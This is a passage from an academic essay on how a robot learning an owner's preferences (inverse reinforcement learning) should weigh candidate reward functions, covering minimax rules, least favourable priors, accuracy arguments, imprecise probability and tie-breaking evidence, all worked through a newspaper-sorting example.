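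Mongin replies that knowing the causes of people's preferences would not make all observers agree. A rich, anxious banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker could understand each other's lives perfectly and each still prefer to be the other. If observers can differ in this way, each has their own exchange rates between people, and the psychological facts alone don't determine a single set.

People seem to compare utilities when they can. *Two-Person Bargaining*, by Nydegger and Owen, tested Nash's conditions on thirty pairs of people. The results conformed to symmetry and to the condition about removing options, but consistently violated independence from units. Nydegger and Owen suggest the participants were trying to compare their utilities. This is evidence that people find the comparison natural, but not that they compare correctly.

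A designer who accepts Harsanyi's view can use what we know about people to set the scale. Suppose the designer judges that an owner who is saving newspapers cares five times as much about the outcome as one who wants them gone. The scores under $R_2$ become 0 for recycling, 50 for the second crate and 30 for the cellar. With equal probabilities, the expected scores are 5, 25 and 18, so the robot starts a second crate, whereas under the original scores it would have taken the papers to the cellar.

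If the designer is unsure of the factor, the choice of unit matters again. Suppose the savers care either five times as much as the others or one fifth as much, with equal probability. If we fix the scores under $R_1$, the average factor for $R_2$ is $(5+0.2)/2=2.6$, and the robot starts a second crate. If we fix the scores under $R_2$ instead, the average factor for $R_1$ is also 2.6, and the robot recycles the papers. To average over exchange rates, the designer needs a third unit that means the same thing in both cases. Harsanyi's function $V$ would provide one if we knew it well enough.

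## Can equal weights be defended as a hedge against ignorance?

A designer who has no probabilities for the candidate reward functions, and no common unit for comparing them, may still have to decide what the robot does. The designer could defend equal weights as a precaution, on the grounds that a robot that treats $R_1$ and $R_2$ equally can't do too badly whichever is correct. This defense doesn't claim that the two are equally likely.

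Statisticians study precautions of this kind under the name of minimax rules. Let $L(R,\delta)$ be the expected loss when $R$ is correct and the robot follows the decision rule $\delta$, which may involve tossing a coin. A minimax rule makes the largest of these losses as small as possible:

$$\min_\delta\,\max_R\,L(R,\delta)$$

In their lecture notes, Berestycki and Sejdinovic (2019) describe this as insurance for someone who knows nothing about the truth, and warn that it can perform poorly on average.

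If we measure loss by low scores, the robot should choose the action whose lowest score is highest. In the original newspaper table, recycling and the second crate can each score 0, while the cellar always scores 6, so the robot uses the cellar. Adding 20 to every score under $R_2$ leaves the owner's preferences unchanged, but the lowest scores become 10 for recycling, 0 for the second crate and 6 for the cellar, so the robot recycles the papers.

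Minimax regret avoids this problem. The regret of an action under $R$ is the best available score under $R$ minus the action's score, so adding a constant to $R$ does not change the regret. The largest regrets are 10 for recycling, 10 for the second crate and 4 for the cellar, with or without the extra 20 points. But regret depends on units. If we multiply $R_1$ by 10, the largest regrets become 10, 100 and 40, and the robot recycles.

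Regret also depends on options that the robot rejects. Suppose it could hire a firm to clear the whole hall, which would score 18 if the owner wants the papers gone and $-10$ if the owner is saving them. The largest possible regret is then 10 for recycling, 18 for the second crate, 12 for the cellar and 20 for the firm. If the robot has to pick a single action, adding the firm changes its choice from the cellar to recycling, even though it doesn't hire the firm.

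### Why a hedge can share the symmetry

In the example of three identical chairs around a round table, the robot scores 1 if it leaves the tray by the chair the owner wants and 0 otherwise. If it always picks the same chair, it may score 0. If it picks each chair with probability 1/3, its expected score is 1/3 whichever chair the owner wants. No rule can guarantee a higher expected score, because three probabilities that add up to 1 can't all exceed 1/3.

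The same thing happens in any problem with a finite symmetry group $G$. Suppose that transforming the reward function and the action together never changes the loss, so that $L(gR,ga)=L(R,a)$. Take any minimax rule $\delta$, and let $\delta_g$ be the rule that takes action $ga$ whenever $\delta$ would take $a$. Now pick one of the transformations at random, with equal probability, and follow the corresponding $\delta_g$. The expected loss of this averaged rule $\bar\delta$ is

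$$L(R,\bar\delta)=\frac1{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}L(g^{-1}R,\delta)\;\le\;\max_{R'}L(R',\delta)$$

because an average can't exceed the largest of its terms. The averaged rule is therefore minimax too, and it treats interchangeable candidates alike. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) uses a version of this result for compact groups to make minimax rules easier to compute, since we can then restrict the search to symmetric rules.

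The result guarantees that at least one minimax rule shares the symmetry, but others may not. It also applies to the robot's actions, not its beliefs. A robot that gave each chair a probability of 1/3 would expect the same score from each, so it could leave the tray by the same chair every night, whereas the hedging robot has to randomise.

We can connect the hedge to a prior by imagining an opponent who picks the owner's reward function to make the robot's task as hard as possible. The opponent's best strategy is a least favourable prior, which maximises the lowest expected loss that a robot could achieve if it knew the prior. At the round table, a robot that knew the prior would serve the most probable chair, so the opponent does best by making all three equally probable. We therefore get equal weights without claiming that they describe the owner.

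This argument can even determine weights that symmetry doesn't. In the sitting room with two side chairs and one in the middle, the reflection gave $R_L$ and $R_R$ the same probability $a$ but didn't determine $a$. The tray scored 10 by the chair the owner wanted, 4 one chair away and 0 two chairs away. Suppose the robot puts it by the middle chair with probability $m$ and by each side chair with probability $(1-m)/2$. Its expected score is $5-m$ if the owner wants a side chair and $4+6m$ if the owner wants the middle one. The guaranteed expected score is highest when these are equal, at $m=1/7$, where it is about 4.86.

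The least favourable prior likewise gives $R_M$ a weight of only 1/7 and each side candidate 3/7. If each candidate had a weight of 1/3, a robot that knew the prior could score 6 by using the middle, so an opponent choosing the prior would avoid equal weights. $R_M$ gets a low weight because the middle is close to every other position, not because owners rarely sit there.

### When one mistake costs more than another

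Now suppose there are two candidates and the robot must serve one of them. The evidence for them is perfectly symmetrical, but failing an owner with $R_1$ costs 10 points and failing an owner with $R_2$ costs 1. Let $q$ be the probability that the robot serves $R_1$. Its expected loss is $10(1-q)$ if $R_1$ is correct and $q$ if $R_2$ is correct. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

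$$10(1-q)=q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{10}{11}$$

The robot then loses about 0.91 points on average in either case. Tossing a fair coin would have risked an expected loss of 5.

The least favourable prior puts more weight on $R_2$. If $R_1$ has probability $p$, serving $R_1$ has an expected loss of $1-p$ and serving $R_2$ has an expected loss of $10p$. A robot that knows $p$ chooses the option with the smaller expected loss, and that loss is greatest when $1-p=10p$, or $p=1/11$. The opponent needs to give $R_1$ only a small probability because wrongly serving $R_2$ loses 10. So the robot serves $R_1$ ten times out of eleven, even though the least favourable prior gives $R_1$ a probability of only $1/11$. A designer who confused the two numbers would get the robot's behaviour badly wrong.

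Neither number is one half, because swapping the candidates changes the losses. Symmetry justifies an equal hedge only if the stakes are symmetric as well as the evidence. Stakes are seldom equal in practice, and they aren't in the newspaper example, because nobody can recover the newspapers from the lorry. If the candidates have no common unit, we can't say whether the stakes are equal, so treating the weights as a hedge rather than as beliefs doesn't avoid the problem of normalisation.

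A strict worst-case rule also ignores evidence about which reward function is more likely. Suppose a survey shows that 99% of similar owners have $R_2$. The minimax robot still serves $R_1$ ten times out of eleven, with an expected loss of 0.91. Always serving $R_2$ would have an expected loss of 0.1.

### The most accurate credences in the worst case

Another version of the hedge applies to beliefs instead of actions. Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, describes an argument that credences should be uniform. The argument assumes that we should aim for accuracy, meaning high credence in truths and low credence in falsehoods, and that it is irrational to hold a set of credences if another set has a lower worst-case inaccuracy.

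To see how this works, take three candidates and measure inaccuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between our credences and the truth, counting the true candidate as 1 and the others as 0. Uniform credences have an inaccuracy of

$$\left(1-\tfrac13\right)^2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2=\tfrac23$$

whichever candidate is true. Credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an inaccuracy of only 0.38 if the first candidate is true, but 0.98 if the third is.

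The general proof uses a property of the Brier score called strict propriety. If we calculate expected inaccuracy using any set of probabilities, that set has a lower expected inaccuracy than any other. Under the uniform distribution, expected inaccuracy is the average across the three candidates, so every rival's average is above 2/3. A rival's inaccuracy must therefore exceed 2/3 for at least one candidate, which makes its worst case worse than the uniform distribution's.

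The argument is valid, but it assumes a particular list of candidates. Splitting $R_2$ in two lowers the credence in $R_1$, as it did under the principle of indifference. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, gives the example of a six-year-old godson who knows only that Joe, Donald and Jo are running for president. The child could give each a third, or could first divide his credence equally between Joe winning and Joe losing. Pettigrew had earlier argued that the child should use the finest division his concepts allow, but now rejects that argument. For a robot, the finest division would be whatever list its designer entered.

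*Justifying the principle of indifference* (Williamson 2018) gives a parallel argument about practical losses. It assumes that we lose nothing by fully believing a truth, that the loss grows as our credence in it falls, that the loss on a claim depends only on our credence in that claim, and that losses on independent matters add up. These assumptions imply that a credence $B$ in a true claim has loss $-k\log B$, for some positive constant $k$. We then choose the credences that minimise the worst expected loss over all the probabilities that the evidence allows. If the evidence allows equal probabilities, the best credences are equal.

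This principle requires less than symmetry does. Suppose we learn that between 40% and 90% of households want their old newspapers gone. The evidence clearly favours $R_1$, but it allows 50%, so Williamson's rule gives $R_1$ a credence of one half. In this case the equal weighting is a hedge. Williamson prefers this practical reading to the one about accuracy because he thinks equal credences go well beyond the evidence and so need a practical justification.

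However, if the losses are practical, the stakes matter again. Williamson uses the same $k$ for every claim and requires a weighting that treats no possibility as more important than the others. If mistakes about $R_1$ lead to losses ten times as large, the worst-case losses balance when $-10\log p=-\log(1-p)$, which gives $R_1$ a credence of about 0.835. Williamson assumes that we don't know which choices we will use our credences to make, and in that case a common $k$ may be reasonable. But the newspaper robot knows its options and their scores, so it would do better to apply the worst-case rule to those directly.

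### Too cautious to gamble, and too cautious to learn

The worst-case principle is much harder to accept than the mathematics. Pettigrew asks us to compare two options when we know nothing about which of two possibilities is true:

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1.01 |
| Option B | 0.99 | 1,000 |

Maximin, which ranks options only by their lowest score, requires us to choose A. But it is surely permissible to give up a hundredth of a point for a chance at 1,000 points. Minimax regret would have us choose B, so this objection applies specifically to maximin, which is the rule the accuracy argument uses.

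A less cautious rule, proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives weight $\lambda$ to the best case and $1-\lambda$ to the worst. Pettigrew shows that, for credences over $n$ possibilities, the uniform distribution is still best if $\lambda$ is at most $1/n$. If $\lambda$ is larger, we should pick a favourite, give it a credence of $\lambda$ and divide the rest equally. With three candidates and $\lambda=3/4$, the credences would be 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Symmetry between the candidates doesn't rule out these unequal credences, because the rule allows any of the three to be the favourite. With 1,000 candidates, equal credences are no longer best once the weight on the best case exceeds 0.1%.

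Pettigrew concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to risk, and therefore a range of priors. On this view, a designer may choose equal weights out of caution, but one who chooses unequal weights isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that credences chosen this cautiously can prevent us from learning from experience. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with an urn that holds either three green balls and one purple or three purple and one green. We draw a ball, put it back and draw again. The urn's contents and the two colours drawn can combine in eight ways, and the worst-case rule gives each combination a credence of 1/8. If the first ball is green, four combinations remain, each with credence 1/4. The urn is mostly green in two of them, so our credence that it is mostly green is still 1/2, and so is our credence that the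 next ball will be green.

We can avoid this by giving equal credence only to the two urns and calculating the chances of each colour from their contents. Drawing a green ball then raises the probability of the mostly green urn to 3/4 and the probability of a second green ball to 5/8. Pettigrew thinks there are good reasons to prefer these credences, but accepts that someone who keeps the credences of 1/8 is not irrational.

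That concession doesn't help a machine whose purpose is to learn. A robot that spread its credence equally over every combination of a reward function and a month of behaviour would learn nothing about its owner from observing that month. Bayesian IRL avoids this by putting the prior on reward functions alone and using the choice model to determine how probable each behaviour is under each reward function. Myrvold's objection defeats the advice to use the finest available division, but not an equal prior over reward functions.

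### Best case, worst case and average

We can compare these approaches with the alternatives on the version of the newspaper problem in which the cellar scores 4. Lazzati and Metelli sort IRL methods by how they choose among reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well.

Best-case methods take any reward function from the feasible set and plan with it. They work perfectly if that function happens to be the owner's. If the software returns $R_1$ first, our robot recycles the papers because of the search order alone. Lazzati and Metelli cite several empirical studies in which such methods failed to transfer behaviour to new settings.

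Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret over the feasible set. If our robot had to pick one action, it would use the cellar, which has a largest regret of 6. If it could randomise, it would do better to flip a fair coin between recycling and the second crate, which gives an expected score of 5 under both candidates, compared with the cellar's 4. But the robot will actually score either 10 or 0, so the guaranteed average matters less to an owner with one hall and one set of newspapers than to a company with thousands of customers.

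These methods also need someone to limit the feasible set, since rescaling the rewards can make any positive regret as large as we like. The method Lazzati and Metelli describe therefore keeps every reward between $-1$ and 1, and they point out that nobody knows what bias this limit introduces. The same range raised doubts earlier as a prior, and using it here is a judgement about how much is at stake.

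Minimax regret is also hard to compute. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the rewards, so its maximum lies at a corner of the allowed region. A box with 500 rewards, one for each action in each square of a 10-by-10 grid, has more than $10^{150}$ corners. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* gives a general method for finding minimax rules by repeated play against an imaginary opponent. It combines the best replies to many priors into one randomised rule. But the method needs a procedure for finding a rule's worst case, which is the hard step here.

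Average-case methods are easier to run, because the robot can plan with the average reward function. With equal weights, recycling and the second crate tie at 5, and the robot can choose either. But these methods need a prior, and even the prior that Lazzati and Metelli designed to treat policies equally changes with the list of actions.

| Method | What the robot does | Score under $R_1$ | Score under $R_2$ |
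|---|---|---|---|
| Best case, with $R_1$ returned first | Recycles | 10 | 0 |
| Worst case, one action | Uses the cellar | 4 | 4 |
| Worst case, coin allowed | Recycles or starts a crate, at random | 5 on average | 5 on average |
| Average, equal weights | Either recycles or starts a crate | 10 or 0 | 0 or 10 |
| Phones the owner first, at a cost of 1 | Does what the owner says | 9 | 9 |

### A set of priors

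A designer who can't defend any one prior could give the robot a set of priors, an approach called imprecise probability. This is less drastic than Norton's state of complete ignorance, because each prior in the set still obeys the probability calculus and Bayes' rule.

Suppose the probability of $R_1$ could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Recycling then has an expected score between 3 and 7, and so does the second crate, while the cellar always scores 4. These ranges don't tell the robot what to do until we add another rule, and the obvious rules disagree:

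- If the robot wants the highest guaranteed expected score from a single action, it uses the cellar.
- If it may take any action that is best under at least one prior, it can recycle or start a second crate, but it can't use the cellar.
- If it only has to avoid actions that the same alternative beats under every prior, it can do any of the three.

A small improvement to one option may not end the indecision. If recycling gained a point under both candidates, it would still be worse than the second crate when $R_1$ has a probability of 0.3. The set accurately represents the designer's doubt, but the robot still has to choose what to do with the papers.

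The cautious rule can also make the robot miss a guaranteed gain, which is Elga's objection to inexact probabilities. Suppose one errand gains 15 points if the owner is saving the papers and loses 10 otherwise, while another loses 10 if the owner is saving them and gains 15 otherwise. The lowest expected score of each errand is $-2.5$, so a robot that considers them one at a time refuses both, even though doing both would gain 5 points whether or not the owner is saving the papers.

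More watching can't shrink the set either, since the newspaper-carrying doesn't change the odds under any of the priors.

### Evidence that breaks the tie

The robot needs a situation in which the candidate reward functions predict different behaviour from the owner. If it can't phone the owner, it could leave one old newspaper beside the recycling bin and see what the owner does. Suppose an owner who wants the papers gone leaves it there 90% of the time, while an owner who is saving them overlooks it and leaves it there 20% of the time.

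| What the owner does | $R_1$, starting from 0.3 | $R_1$, starting from 0.5 | $R_1$, starting from 0.7 | Best action under all three priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the newspaper | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.91 | Recycle |
| Takes it back inside | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.23 | Start a second crate |

After one observation, the same action is best under every prior in the set, so it no longer matters whether one half was the right starting point. The result does depend on the two percentages, but unlike the original one half, a designer can check them by studying how people behave.

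Work on imperfect demonstrators gives some evidence that such data are worth looking for. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to rule out some reward functions if they spend enough of their time on actions nobody had demonstrated before and the stated limit on their mistakes is strict enough. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with 20 portals that moved it to other squares. Each demonstrator could use only one portal, so all of them performed poorly. Under the reward function learned from one demonstrator, the truly best behaviour scored 0.389 below the apparent optimum. With all 20 demonstrators, the gap was 0.043. For a standard method that fitted one reward function to the pooled data, the gap barely shrank, from 0.564 to 0.550.

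These demonstrators helped because each showed a choice that the others hadn't. Twenty recordings of the same portal would have left the other ambiguities unresolved. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs limits on the demonstrators' mistakes and that these limits may not be available in practice.

When ties remain, Kim and colleagues assume that some baseline policy is much worse than the demonstrators' and choose the reward function that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of it. For a language model, the baseline can be the model before fine-tuning. This method is an alternative to weighting the remaining candidates equally, and it relies on a substantive claim about which behaviour is bad. It can't break a tie between $R_1$ and $R_2$ if both assign the same value to carrying newspapers to the crate.

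Sometimes the robot has to act before any answer arrives. It can then hedge by choosing an action that it can undo. Suppose the owner will be back tomorrow and can be relied on to answer. The robot could start a second crate tonight and recycle everything tomorrow if the owner wants the papers gone, with a loss of 2 points for the delay. This plan scores 8 under $R_1$ and 10 under $R_2$. Recycling tonight is better only if

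$$10p>8p+10(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\frac56$$

So the robot should wait whether $p$ is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the designer doesn't have to defend equal weights. This depends on the second crate being easy to undo and on the owner's answer being informative. For the perverse owner, treating the answer as informative would still require a normative assumption.
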